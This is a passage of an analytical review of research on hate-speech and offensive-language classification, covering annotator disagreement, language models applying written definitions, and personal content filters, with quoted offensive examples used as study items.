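If "offensive" meant the same thing in every dataset, classifiers trained on different datasets should mostly agree. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) tested this with nine classifiers in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*. They trained eight copies of BERT, each on a different well-known dataset, and added Detoxify, a public model trained on Jigsaw's data. They reduced the original labels, which covered hate, aggression, toxicity and offence, to "offensive" or "not offensive".

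Nine classifiers were run on three million YouTube comments, a million each from the channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Agreement among the nine, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.27 for CNN, 0.25 for Fox News and 0.22 for MSNBC. Nearly half of the comments were flagged by none of the classifiers, and only 0.03% were flagged by all nine. About 17.5% were flagged by exactly one, so whether a site hid one of these would depend on which classifier it used.

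Classifiers disagree partly because some flag more texts than others. In the training data, the share of texts labelled offensive ranged from 9% for comments by Wikipedia editors to 83% for Davidson and colleagues' tweets, and a model trained on the second will probably flag more. But the models also learned different things from their datasets. Yin and Zubiaga saw the same effect when they swapped collections. On Davidson and colleagues' tweets, a model trained on that collection reached an average F1 of 0.75, and one trained on Caselli and colleagues' relabelled tweets reached 0.47. Low agreement between classifiers therefore shows that these "offensive" labels aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't prove that offence is subjective.

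The second half of the study is about people. Weerasooriya and colleagues had about 20 Americans judge each of 2,310 comments, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents. Annotators said how offensive they found a comment and how offensive they thought supporters of the other two affiliations would find it. The researchers call this second judgement vicarious offence. These are the kappas between the groups' majority answers:

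| Comparison | General comments | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats' and Republicans' own reactions | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Democrats' and independents' own reactions | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Independents' and Republicans' own reactions | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Republicans' predictions and Democrats' reactions | 0.38 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Democrats' predictions and Republicans' reactions | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

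On general comments, trying to predict the other side's reactions hardly helped. Republicans' predictions for Democrats matched at 0.38, but they would have reached 0.34 by reporting their own reactions. On abortion and guns, the predictions were no better than chance. The figures for guns are so low for every pair, including Democrats and independents, that careless answers or the choice of comments may have contributed.

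Two groups can agree about what offends a third and both be wrong. Republicans and independents largely agreed on which abortion comments would offend Democrats (0.57), but neither group's predictions matched what Democrats found offensive. A team of moderators with similar politics could therefore have a high agreement score and still misjudge the readers it was trying to protect. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, did not solve the problem when asked to make the same predictions.

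The makeup of the annotator pool can determine which comments a model learns to hide, which is a strong argument against using a single model of offence for all readers. In the study's pilot, 66% of the annotators were Democrats, and the researchers reduced this to 35% in the final study. Suppose that one comment offends 80% of Democrats and 20% of everyone else, while another offends 20% of Democrats and 80% of everyone else. The first comment would offend 60% of the pilot's annotators and the second 40%. In the final pool, the figures would be 41% and 59%. A model trained on the majority's answers would therefore learn to hide the first comment if it used the pilot's pool and the second if it used the final one. Balancing the pool makes the result fairer to the groups involved, but it still produces one verdict for readers who react in opposite ways.

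The annotators did not treat offence as a sufficient reason for removal. Democrats and Republicans each wanted to remove 23% of the general comments that their own group found offensive, and independents wanted to remove 17%.

The study cannot show that annotators would agree more easily about discrimination, because nobody asked them about it. They might not, since annotators' politics predicts their ratings of racism too.

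### Does training on separate labels help?

Most of this research documents errors without testing whether separate labels would reduce them. Such a test requires training one model on mixed labels and another on separate labels for the same texts. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, using memes, which are pictures with a short text on them. The team took 2,030 memes from a widely used collection that already labelled each one as hateful or not, and added labels for incivility, meaning a rude or dismissive tone, and intolerance, which includes prejudice, stereotyping, calls for segregation and attacks on political opponents.

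Half of the memes were neither uncivil nor intolerant, and 31% were both. Another 13% were only uncivil, and 6% were intolerant but civil. The team then trained two open models, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, on different sets of labels. Each cell gives the F1, first for LLaVA and then for Qwen:

| Labels used in training | Finding hateful memes | Finding intolerant memes |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful only | 0.67 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.78 |
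| Incivility and intolerance | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.74 |
| All three | 0.75 / 0.81 | 0.74 / 0.81 |

Separate labels alone were not clearly better. They raised LLaVA's score for finding intolerant memes by 0.01 and lowered Qwen's by 0.04. Training on all three labels gave the best results, so the new labels added useful information, although these models also had more labels to learn from.

Herrmann and colleagues emphasise that the separate labels led to fewer misses. Trained on the single label, LLaVA missed 75% of hateful memes and Qwen 58%. Trained on the separate labels, they missed 52% and 36% of intolerant memes. But hatefulness and intolerance are different targets, and false alarms rose to 9% for both models, from 1% for LLaVA and 4% for Qwen. Lowering the threshold of the models trained on the single label might have had a similar effect.

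The memes were also a weak test of separating offence from hateful discrimination, because the original label did not mix them much. It matched the intolerance label on 89% of memes and had a correlation of 0.76 with it, compared with 0.59 for incivility. Its definition of hate covered attacks on people because of characteristics such as race or religion, and did not mention rudeness. Separate labels should help more where annotators were asked a vaguer question. An earlier study of tweets about immigration, on which Herrmann and colleagues based their own, found that classifiers trained on several labels outperformed classifiers trained on coarser datasets. But the earlier study apparently compared classifiers trained on different texts, so the labels may not explain the difference.

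To test the effect of mixed labels directly, researchers could collect two sets of labels for the same dataset, one from a single question about hatefulness and the other from separate questions about discrimination and offence. They could then train the same model on each set and compare the results on harmless African American English, reclaimed slurs and politely worded stereotypes. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

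## Whether language models can follow a written definition of hate

Collecting separate labels for discrimination and offence is slow, because people have to reread thousands of comments under new guidelines. Moderators can now save time by giving a language model a written definition of hate speech and asking whether a comment fits it. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) contrasts this approach with conventional classifiers, which may need new labels when the policy changes. A site that wants to stop treating swearing as hate speech can instead edit the definition it gives the model.

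Giving a language model a written definition of hate would largely keep annotators' feelings from determining what counts as hate, provided the model applies that definition. If it relies instead on a general idea of hate speech learned in training, hate and offence will again be mixed.

### One comment under a written rule

A short prompt might read:

> Hate speech expresses hatred towards people because of their race, religion, sex, disability or sexual orientation, or demeans them as members of such a group. Offensive language is not in itself hate speech. Ignore swearing, and ignore insults that have nothing to do with a group. Answer "hate" or "not hate".

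Suppose the comment is "Bloody women drivers! I've been stuck behind one for half an hour." The model should ignore "bloody", as the rule requires, and check whether the comment is about a group. It is, because "women drivers" blames one driver's slowness on her sex. The model then has to decide whether the comment demeans women. The comment relies on the stereotype that women drive badly, which points to "hate", though many people would find that word too strong for a complaint about traffic. If the comment had begun "Bloody drivers!", there would be no group and the answer would be "not hate".

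The sentence about offensive language stops the swear word from counting as hate. But the rule doesn't specify how mild a stereotype can be and still demean someone. The model has to decide that from its training, much as Röttger and colleagues' control group relied on their own views. Whoever wrote the rule could settle the question by adding that every stereotype about a protected group counts, or that only open contempt does. This comment would be hateful under the first version but not the second.

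In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on such opposite answers, giving it the same texts with different labels under different policies. One policy might ban even subtle slights against many groups, while another bans only violent threats against a few. "Men are better leaders than women" would probably break the first policy but certainly not the second. A model can't get both labels right by learning which texts look hateful, so it has to use the wording of the policy. The policies also had to be precise. Chakrabarti and colleagues warn that a rule against "offensive content about protected groups" lets a model succeed by relying on common associations about what is offensive.

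CoPE reached an F1 of 91% for hate speech on texts and policies held out from training, while the much larger GPT-4o reached 87%. Both scored 84% on an outside dataset. However, a tool powered by GPT-4 produced most of the labels for the first test. The team mainly checked texts on which two wordings of the same policy had given different results, so any mistake the tool made under both wordings would have gone unnoticed.

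### Telling a model to ignore offence

Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, tested an instruction much like the one above on two small models, using 500 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' collection. They first asked the models which tweets to remove, without giving any criteria. Llama 3.1 8B removed 75% of them and Mistral 7B removed 83%. The researchers then told the models to remove only tweets that explicitly dehumanised people because of a protected characteristic, and not to remove anything merely for being rude or likely to offend. The table shows how many of the earlier removals each model reversed:

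| Original coders' label | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 74.5% | 88.5% |
| Offensive | 67.0% | 81.8% |
| Hate speech | 23.3% | 55.0% |

Llama still removed a third of the offensive tweets it had removed before, despite being told directly not to remove tweets for being offensive. Some of those removals may have been correct, since the original coders often treated words that demean women as merely offensive.

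Both models reversed more removals of offensive tweets than of hateful ones, as the rule requires. But a model that had only become more lenient, as ShieldGemma did in the reclaimed-slur audit by Chance and Chang, would also have restored the mildest tweets first. Distinguishing these explanations would require a test set that included vicious insults unrelated to any group and mild remarks related to one. The baseline is also flawed because the first prompt, as published, called every text a "health claim", even tweets about other subjects, which may have affected how many tweets the models removed.

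### What definitions changed in HateDecide

*To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested definitions on more models and datasets in HateDecide, an evaluation from October 2026. It covered CoPE and six configurations of "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The four datasets were HateXplain, HateCheck, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and Dynamic, a collection of texts that annotators wrote to fool classifiers. Each model classified the same texts twice, once with only the question and the possible answers, and once with the dataset's own definition as well. Across the seven models and four datasets, this made 28 comparisons.

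The definition significantly improved agreement with the dataset's labels in 8 comparisons and significantly reduced it in 8. The other 12 were inconclusive. Definitions changed between 2.8% and 28% of predictions across the six configurations, but many of the changes were for the worse. The table gives some examples, with the last column in points of macro-F1, the average of the F1 for hateful texts and the F1 for the rest.

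| Model and dataset | Predictions changed | Corrected | Made wrong | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, HateXplain | 27.9% | 22.4% | 5.5% | +19.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Dynamic | 19.1% | 7.9% | 11.2% | +0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Dynamic | 20.9% | 7.1% | 13.8% | −7.2 |
| Jev, HateCheck | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.4% | +0.1 |

In the second row, nearly one in five predictions changed, but the overall score barely moved. A site that looked only at the score would conclude that its new definition had made no difference, even though it would be treating many users' comments differently. According to Paschalides and colleagues, *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* also found that more specific definitions do not consistently help.

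These results cast doubt on the idea that a clear definition is enough to make models separate hate from offence as annotators do. The definition used on HateXplain stated that offensive language is not automatically hate. Even so, when the models had to choose between hate, offensive and normal, GPT-6 Sol labelled as hate 42% of the posts that annotators had labelled offensive, and Laya, a much smaller model, did the same with 46%. A simple word-counting classifier trained on HateXplain's labels matched those labels better than either model did.

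The evidence about the strongest models is more limited. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna always received the definition, so HateDecide can't show whether the definition helped them.

### Splitting the definition into questions

Paschalides and colleagues also tried breaking each definition into parts, an approach they call decomposition. For three of the datasets, the model answered separate questions about whether the text targeted people because of a group they belong to and whether it was abusive. A fixed rule then labelled the text hateful only if both answers were yes. For Dynamic, the questions covered who was targeted, whether the hostility was intentional and what form it took.

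Across ten models and three datasets, this improved classification in 6 of 30 comparisons, worsened it in 11 and had no clear effect in 13. On HateCheck, it improved classification for none of the ten models and worsened it for three.

Part of the reason is that errors add up across questions. If a model answers each of two questions correctly for 90% of hateful texts, and its mistakes are unrelated, only 81% of those texts get two correct answers. With three questions, the share with all correct answers falls to 73%. A single question that the model often gets wrong can lower it much further. Decider, another small model, identified 76% of HateCheck's hateful texts when asked directly and 17% when asked in parts.

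But the largest improvement came from distinguishing rudeness from discrimination. When asked directly, Qwen3.5-2B called almost every comment in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus hateful. Decomposition corrected 1,255 of the false alarms. In 96% of these corrections, a separate question about the target let this weak model record that the comment was abusive but did not target anyone's identity.

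Stronger models didn't benefit in this way. Neither GPT model improved significantly on any dataset, and GPT-6 Sol lost nearly 6 points on HateXplain. Using 200 labelled texts to adjust a direct classifier's threshold often worked as well as asking more questions. Decomposition clearly beat this simpler method in only one of nine tests and clearly lost in three. Its practical advantage is that a moderator can see which answer led to the decision and check it.

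Another way to fill the gaps in a rule is to show the model earlier decisions. Mazzoni and Failla found that Jev generally did better when it also received the five most similar cases that people had already decided, but Laya often just flagged more or fewer texts without getting better at telling which ones broke the rule. If the people who made the earlier decisions confused offence with hate, using their cases reintroduces that confusion.

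### Asking about hate and offence together

A model that applies a definition of hate should give the same answer whether or not it also has to label offence. Reiter and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with seven language models and the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' experiment on layout. The definitions stayed the same throughout. The models labelled offence and hate in separate requests, together with offence first, or together with hate first. They saw tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and answered with or without stating their confidence. The researchers ran each of the twelve resulting designs three times.

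Repeating the same design produced nearly the same labels, with a median kappa of 0.91. The median was 0.76 when the same model was used with different designs. Agreement with the human majority was lower, at 0.54. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53%, depending on the model and the design.

The next table shows how asking the two questions together affected hate speech labels. The first column of figures is for single tweets with no request for confidence. Changes are in percentage points.

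| Model | Hate speech, asked separately | Together, offence first | Together, hate first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.4% | −5.5 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 24.2% | +11.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 34.0% | −2.6 | +2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.2% | −1.4 | −8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.5% | +4.9 | +0.1 |
| Llama 4 | 34.9% | +7.5 | +3.8 |

Asking about offence first raised the share labelled as hate by 2.3 percentage points on average, but the effect varied by model. The share rose by nearly 12 points for Mistral Large 3, fell for GPT-4o-mini and hardly changed for GPT-5.4. The fall for GPT-4o-mini is evidence against one possible explanation, that answering "yes" to offence makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to hate. The GPT-5.4 result suggests that the problem may be smaller in better models, but a single model is weak evidence.

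Asking the questions together, with offence first, also raised the share of tweets that the models labelled offensive by 2.7 percentage points, whereas Kern and colleagues' annotators used that label less when both questions shared a screen. A team therefore can't use an experiment with human annotators to find the safest layout for a model. Asking the questions in separate requests prevents one answer from influencing the other, but it doesn't ensure that either is right.

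### Whether assigned personas move the line

Some researchers tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person, hoping to reproduce the range of views among human annotators. This makes some sense for offence, but a persona should not affect whether a text meets a written definition of hate.

Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, gave three models 21 personas, each with one trait, such as "Muslim", "right-wing" or "no formal education". The models sorted 500 HateXplain posts into normal, offensive and hate speech. GPT-OSS-120B gave similar labels whatever the persona, with agreement between personas (alpha) of 0.81 to 0.86. Mistral Medium was also fairly stable except between political personas, where agreement fell to 0.57. Qwen3-32B's labels varied more, with agreement of 0.52 to 0.66.

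Personas changed whether the models classed some posts as offensive or hateful, but the size of the effect depended on the model. All three models overstated severity with or without a persona. Under nearly every persona, GPT-OSS classed more than half of the offensive posts as hateful, although the sample contained only 75 offensive posts.

One post marvelled that white South Africans look "corporate" even in swimming costumes. GPT-OSS labelled it hate speech when answering as someone with higher education, offensive as a left-wing person or someone with no formal education, and normal as a right-wing person. Its reasoning for the persona with no formal education included the line "I ain't never been to school much", which suggests a caricature more than a point of view. On two other tasks, which had answers from real people of the same age and ethnicity as the personas, adding a persona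 generally did not bring the model's answers closer to theirs.

Personas can change a model's answers much more when it has no definition. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, assigned Myers–Briggs personality types to four small models and asked only whether each text was hate speech. On Davidson and colleagues' hateful and offensive tweets, one model gave different answers for 63% of the tweets under two personalities that differ in a single trait. Under one of the two, it leaned towards "yes" for every tweet. A personality description contains no information about hate speech, so it gave the model no reason to change its answers. Repeating the experiment with a detailed definition would show how much of the effect remains.

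### Testing a model against its definition

Agreement with labels is an indirect test of whether a model reflects a definition. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) propose a more direct, three-step test in *DEFVERIFY*.

1. Break the definition into parts. Which groups can be targets, and do they include dominant groups such as men or white people? Do stereotypes and slurs count? Does the text have to encourage hatred, discrimination or violence? For each part, record whether the definition includes it, excludes it or doesn't mention it.
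2. Run the model on simple test sentences that each illustrate one of these parts, and compare the results with what the definition requires. Khurana and colleagues used HateCheck for this and added sentences about men and white people, as well as some that were offensive but not hateful.
3. Where the model fails, search the training data for related examples and check whether they are missing or inconsistently labelled.

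Whether "White men are trash" is hate speech depends on whether the definition allows dominant groups to be targets, so the first step is to read the definition.

Khurana and colleagues applied the procedure to conventional classifiers trained on six datasets. Most failed on something their dataset's definition plainly covered. Those trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets recognised incitement to violence but did only moderately well on group insults, which the definition also mentions. They put only about half of the offensive test sentences in the offensive class. Classifiers trained on Dynamic did best, but they flagged attacks on white people, which Dynamic's definition excludes.

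The first two steps would also work as a test of a language model given a written rule. The sentences are deliberately simple, so a model that fails is not applying the definition even in easy cases. It could pass and still fail on real comments.

### When the labels may be at fault

Someone who trusts written definitions could object that HateDecide measured agreement with annotators' labels rather than whether models follow a definition. If annotators ignored their own definition, a model that follows it will disagree with their labels, and may score lower the more closely it follows it. Paschalides and colleagues accept that agreement with labels does not show adherence to a policy.

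There is good evidence for this reply. Khurana and colleagues found three texts in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus that called men trash, only one of which was labelled as hate. In an older collection, "A woman must be obedient" was labelled "racism". HateXplain's labels are a doubtful standard too. The instructions to its annotators are unpublished, so Paschalides and colleagues had to borrow Davidson and colleagues' definition. Its annotators also classed the remark about swimming costumes as hate speech, although it is hard to find any hatred in it.

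HateDecide's results support the same conclusion. On the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, Decider scored 0.80 and GPT-6 Sol 0.68. On HateCheck, where each sentence was written to have a clear answer, Decider scored 0.73 and GPT-6 Sol 0.98. Decider probably did better on the corpus because its labelling habits happened to match the annotators', since a model that struggles with clear cases is unlikely to be better at applying definitions to difficult ones. HateCheck has been public since 2021 and may have been in GPT-6 Sol's training data, but that would not explain Decider's errors.

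Bad labels don't explain all of the failures. Definitions also failed to help several small models on HateCheck, where the labels are unlikely to be the problem. Reiter and colleagues' comparison between designs doesn't depend on human labels. If a model calls a tweet hateful under one layout but not under another, with the same definition both times, at least one of the answers is wrong.

A better test would use texts that trained people had labelled under two conflicting definitions. Chakrabarti and colleagues came close to this, but software produced most of their labels. Paschalides and colleagues recommend using several definitions and labelling each criterion separately, so that researchers can distinguish a model's mistakes from disagreements between policies. If the second definition differed from the first only by excluding attacks on dominant groups, a model that follows definitions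 should change its answer for "White men are trash" but not for "Women are just so sickening".

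## Rules for everyone and filters for one person

A model that applied its definition of hateful language perfectly could identify "Women are just so sickening" as hateful, but moderators would still have to decide whether to remove the sentence and find out which readers want to avoid it. Cercas Curry and colleagues don't design a moderation system, but one built on their argument would need two outputs, one for whether a text is hateful and one for whether a particular reader would find it offensive.

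One output is a public judgement of whether a comment is discriminatory under the site's published rule. This judgement is the same for every reader, and anyone who disputes it can appeal by citing the rule. The other output is a prediction of how likely a particular user is to want to see the comment, based on their settings and past choices. The user can overrule this prediction because nobody knows better what they want to see.

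Developers would need to train the site-wide discrimination model on prescriptive labels, which come from people applying the rule. They would train the personal filter on each user's own choices. If a site also trained its discrimination model on the comments that users had hidden, their dislikes would again affect what the model treats as discrimination.

Wrongly removing a comment also does more harm than wrongly hiding it. Removal stops everyone from reading what the writer said, while a personal filter hides the comment from only one reader, who can undo the mistake if the filter is good. A site can therefore insist on near certainty before it removes anything, while a user may sensibly choose a filter that hides too much.

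### Four combinations and five actions

A site can remove a comment, reduce its reach (for example by no longer recommending it), label it, hide it for one user or leave it alone. Removal, reduced reach and labels affect everyone, so they should depend on the public judgement, while hiding a comment for one user should depend on the personal prediction.

| | This user is willing to see it | This user would rather not see it |
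|---|---|---|
| **Discriminatory** | Leave, label, reduce reach or remove | The same choice, and hide it for this user if it stays up |
| **Not discriminatory** | Leave | Hide it for this user |

Carla, one of the imaginary annotators who judged "Men are better leaders than women", called it discriminatory and rated it 3 out of 4 for offence. Her filter would hide the comment from her straight away. The site would decide separately what everyone else sees, and Carla's reaction would not count towards removing it.

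Ben agrees with the remark and Anna is too used to it to care, so their filters would leave it visible. A journalist writing about sexism might search for comments like it. But the site can still remove the comment, and then none of them can read it.

The site should hide "Are you fucking stupid?" only for users who would rather not see swearing. It may also have public rules against threats or harassment, and can remove comments that break them. But it shouldn't remove the question as hate speech just because many people disliked it. "I love pizza but I hate hotdogs" needs no action, at least for most readers.

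The top row of the table lists several actions because a finding of discrimination doesn't determine which one is right. The site also has to consider how much harm the comment is likely to do and whether something milder than removal would prevent that harm. "Women need to be protected" might deserve a label or no action, while a call to keep Muslims out of local shops might deserve removal.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, roughly separates the question of whether a post breaks a rule from the question of what to do about it. Its *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* summarises 11 rulings from April 2025. Two concerned Facebook posts showing South Africa's apartheid-era flag. The Board found that the posts broke a Meta rule on hateful ideologies, but a majority voted to leave them up because removal was not the least intrusive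 way to address the harm. In another case, a majority ordered Meta to remove a German post that generalised about immigrants as gang rapists. The post had appeared shortly before the 2024 European elections, and the majority thought it contributed to a heightened risk of violence and discrimination. The Board was split on both decisions, so separating the questions does not make it easy to choose an action.

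A personal filter can also use the site's public judgements. For example, a user could hide everything the site has labelled racist without having to define racism. It would be a mistake for the site to base that label on users' personal filters, because a comment could then be labelled racist just for being unpopular.

### When a user's flag defines hate

PRISM, the experimental system in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, combines judgments of offence and hate. Users flag comments they find offensive or overwhelming. The system records each flagged comment as "hate" and the others as "neutral", then hides new comments that it predicts the same user would flag. The paper recommends that websites also keep basic safety rules for everyone, but PRISM applies its "hate" label separately for each user.

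Each user has a profile with a threshold for each of ten aspects of a comment, such as insult, dehumanisation and violence. A low threshold means the user is sensitive to that aspect. The profile also contains a weight for each aspect and a confidence score, which reaches its maximum once the user has rated 100 comments. New users start with values typical of the whole population.

When a comment arrives, a language model (GPT-4.1-mini in the tests) selects one to three "experts" to assess it. The experts are prompts for the model to analyse the comment as a sociologist, a linguist or a psychologist would, taking the user's profile into account. If their answers differ, the system can add a prompt for the model to judge as the user would. The system then combines the answers to decide whether to hide the comment.

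PRISM updates a threshold $t$ by moving it part of the way towards $s$, the comment's severity on that aspect:

$$t_{\text{new}} = (1 - r)\,t + r\,s$$

The learning rate $r$ starts at about 0.3 and falls to 0.1 after 100 ratings, so a user's early choices count most. When the user flags a comment, PRISM lowers every threshold that is above the comment's severity. When the user doesn't flag it, PRISM raises every threshold that is more than 0.1 below the comment's severity.

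This rule can make PRISM stricter about something that a flagged comment doesn't contain. Suppose that Carla is a new user whose thresholds are all 0.5, and that she flags "Men are better leaders than women", which the experts rate 0.7 for claims about status and 0 for violence. Her threshold for status stays the same, because 0.7 is already above it, but her threshold for violence falls to about 0.35. PRISM can't determine which aspect bothered her, so it lowers her threshold for every aspect the comment lacked. Her later choices may correct this, but the weights won't, because PRISM calculates them from how much severity varies among the comments she has seen, regardless of how she responded to them.

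To test PRISM, the researchers built profiles for 100 annotators from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, chosen to range from very strict to very lenient on the severity scale that Kennedy and colleagues' model estimates. They then compared three filters with the annotators' own labels on 1,702 test items:

| Filter | Macro-F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One filter for everybody | 61.8% | 0.33 |
| One prompt containing the user's profile | 74.5% | 0.58 |
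| PRISM, with several experts | 81.5% | 0.64 |

Nearly two thirds of the improvement came with the profile, and the rest with the experts. PRISM caught 750 of the 752 items that the annotators considered hateful, but it also hid about a third of those they considered neutral (311 of 950). The researchers defend this balance by arguing that seeing unwanted abuse is usually worse than missing a harmless comment. That is reasonable for a filter that users can switch off, but a site that removed a third of its harmless comments would be unusable.

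The size of the improvement is uncertain. No annotator had rated more than 25 comments, and PRISM needs 100 for full confidence. Both personalised filters beat the universal one after only two ratings, which are unlikely to reveal much about anyone, so part of the gain may come from a weak universal filter. BERTweet, a conventional classifier with no user profiles, scored 80.5% on the same corpus in earlier research, though probably not on the same test items.

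PRISM's accuracy measures only how well it predicts each person's labels, so even a perfect score would not show that it detects discrimination. If Carla calls the remark about leaders hateful and Ben calls it neutral, PRISM has to hide the same remark from her and show it to him to get both answers right. If a user flagged every friendly mention of gay people, PRISM would score well by learning to hide those mentions.

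The test also doesn't quite measure what users want to see. The corpus's annotators rated how hateful each comment was, not whether they would want to hide it. Someone can consider a comment hateful and still want to read it, perhaps to reply. PRISM would be a plausible way to make the personal prediction if its developers collected real choices about hiding comments and stopped calling the result "hate".

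### What people want from personal filters

Most people seem to like the idea of choosing for themselves. *Take the Power Back* (Luther, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) cites a nationally representative survey of 984 American adults in which Jhaver and Zhang (2023) found that people preferred personal moderation tools to platform decisions for content that violates norms. Such content includes much more than discrimination, and most people in a national sample are not frequent targets of hate speech.

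Luther and colleagues recruited 40 activists in Germany who used social media for their campaigns and had experienced hate speech online. Their study of Instagram used the Delphi method, in which participants answer similar questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's earlier answers before each new round.

In the opening round, participants rated how important personal moderation was on each of the app's screens, such as the comments, the home feed and the short videos. For the screens they cared about, they also rated three possible features: filtering by word, filtering by topic, and choosing how to handle detected hate speech, for example by blurring it, putting it behind a warning or moving it to a folder to read later. Participants could suggest other features, which the researchers added to the next round. The researchers dropped any screen or feature that fewer than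 half of the participants considered important. In the final round, participants divided a fixed number of points among the remaining features, which forced them to prioritise.

The activists gave priority to screens where people talk to each other or where an algorithm selects the content. In conversations, they tended to want filters they could set up themselves, because they knew what sort of abuse to expect. For content chosen by an algorithm, they wanted more automation and less work. On every screen, they wanted to check what the filter had done and be able to reverse it. This suits the two-output design, because a filter that often hides too much is tolerable only if users can see what it has hidden.

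Luther and colleagues asked participants to imagine an app that often fails to remove hate speech and to design a tool for protecting themselves on it. The results therefore show what people want when the public rule isn't working. They don't show that activists would rather have filters than rules, because participants might have answered differently about an app that enforced its rules.

### Changing a post instead of hiding it

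Hiding an entire post can remove things the user wanted to see. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, describe a man recovering from binge-eating disorder who wanted to keep up with his friends, but pictures of food triggered cravings. Blocking his friends would have cut him off from them. A woman who had recently had a miscarriage found a friend's pregnancy announcement devastating, though she knew the friend had done nothing wrong.

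Rashed and Jahanbakhsh interviewed 12 people about ordinary content that distressed them because of a phobia, trauma or something else in their lives. They then built DIY-MOD, a browser extension that changes the distressing part of a post and leaves the rest. Users describe what they want to avoid in their own words. The extension might blur the food in a photograph, repaint it in an impressionist style or rewrite a sentence, and it marks every change. In a study of people browsing Reddit, it increased their sense of control and safety and let them read things they would otherwise have avoided.

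A pregnancy announcement is one of the clearest cases for a separate personal output. It discriminates against nobody, and no sensible public rule would ban it, but one person may have a very good reason not to want to see it today. A classifier trained on average reactions would not flag it for that person, since nearly everyone else is pleased by the news.

Transformation is riskier when the post is prejudiced. A tool that rewrote "A slut's place is in the kitchen" as "Women belong at home" would remove the insult and keep the sexism. The reader might be less upset, but might also underestimate the writer's hostility. Blurring the sentence and labelling the blur would be safer, because the reader would at least know that something had been hidden.

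### Labels on Bluesky

The social network Bluesky already gives users some of this control. Labelling services, run by the company or by outsiders, attach labels to posts and accounts. Users choose which outside services to follow and can then decide whether a given label hides a post, puts a warning over it or does nothing. Bluesky also removes some content for everyone, whatever their settings. Bluesky chose to offer these controls, but the UK's Online Safety Act includes a duty on the largest services to offer filters to adults.

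Rashed and Jahanbakhsh object that on networks like Bluesky, users can only choose from categories and thresholds that somebody else defines. This is a limitation for filtering offence, because people can be upset by things that no service is likely to label. One person they interviewed had thrown and broken a phone on seeing a picture of a centipede. Shared definitions are closer to an advantage when the label is for discrimination. A label for racism should mean the same thing to everyone who uses it, and a labelling service that defines the term can be criticised for its definition. However, different services can define it differently, and a user who follows only one may never notice.

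### Who does the work, and who still sees the comment

Personal filters can shift work from the company to the people being attacked. A Black user who trained a filter like PRISM by flagging comments would have to read the racist ones first. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* acknowledges this problem and proposes that the site keep enforcing basic standards itself and leave cases that depend heavily on context to the filter. It also proposes letting users adopt a profile made by an organisation they trust, such as a civil rights group, instead of building their own.

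Some tools already work this way. FilterBuddy, which Luther and colleagues describe, generates different spellings of a banned word and lets people import and share word lists. Sharing reduces the work, but somebody still has to read the abuse to keep the lists current, and that person will often belong to the group under attack. If the website doesn't pay for this work, volunteers are doing part of the company's job.

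A filter also changes only what its user sees. If the Muslim father in Waldron's example could filter out the sign, his neighbours and the local shopkeepers would still read it. The assurance Waldron wants to protect depends on what other people see and do, so no private setting can restore it. The father might be worse off, because he would not know that anyone had told shops to turn him away. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh similarly mention that people who block others online can no longer monitor threats.

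The reply is that protecting a group's standing is the purpose of the public rule, and filters were never meant to do it. This is a good answer as long as the company enforces the rule, but it fails if the company treats the existence of filters as a reason to enforce it less.

Relying on users to report comments has much the same effect as relying on filters. Meta told the Oversight Board that since January 2025 it has generally removed hateful conduct only after a user or partner organisation reports it, although it still uses software to look for violations. According to the Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), Meta makes exceptions for countries in crisis and some other high-risk situations. It has also set its automated systems to focus on explicit violations, to reduce mistaken removals.

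The Board was ruling on two posts from May 2025 that used monkey emojis to refer to Black people. One was a video from Brazil about football recruitment, viewed more than 22,000 times and reported by 12 people. The other was a comment on an Irish person's video against racism, which 62 people reported. Meta's classifier did not flag the Brazilian post and could not identify the language of the Irish one, which was in English. No human reviewed the reports. When users appealed, reviewers left both posts up, and Meta removed them only after the Board chose the cases.

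Reports from 74 people made no difference until the Board stepped in. Relying on reports also brings offence back into enforcement, because people report what bothers them. If members of a group have faced so much abuse that they no longer report it, the rule will protect them less, even if its wording stays the same. A site could reduce this problem by also checking a random sample of unreported comments.

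### Meta's rewritten rule

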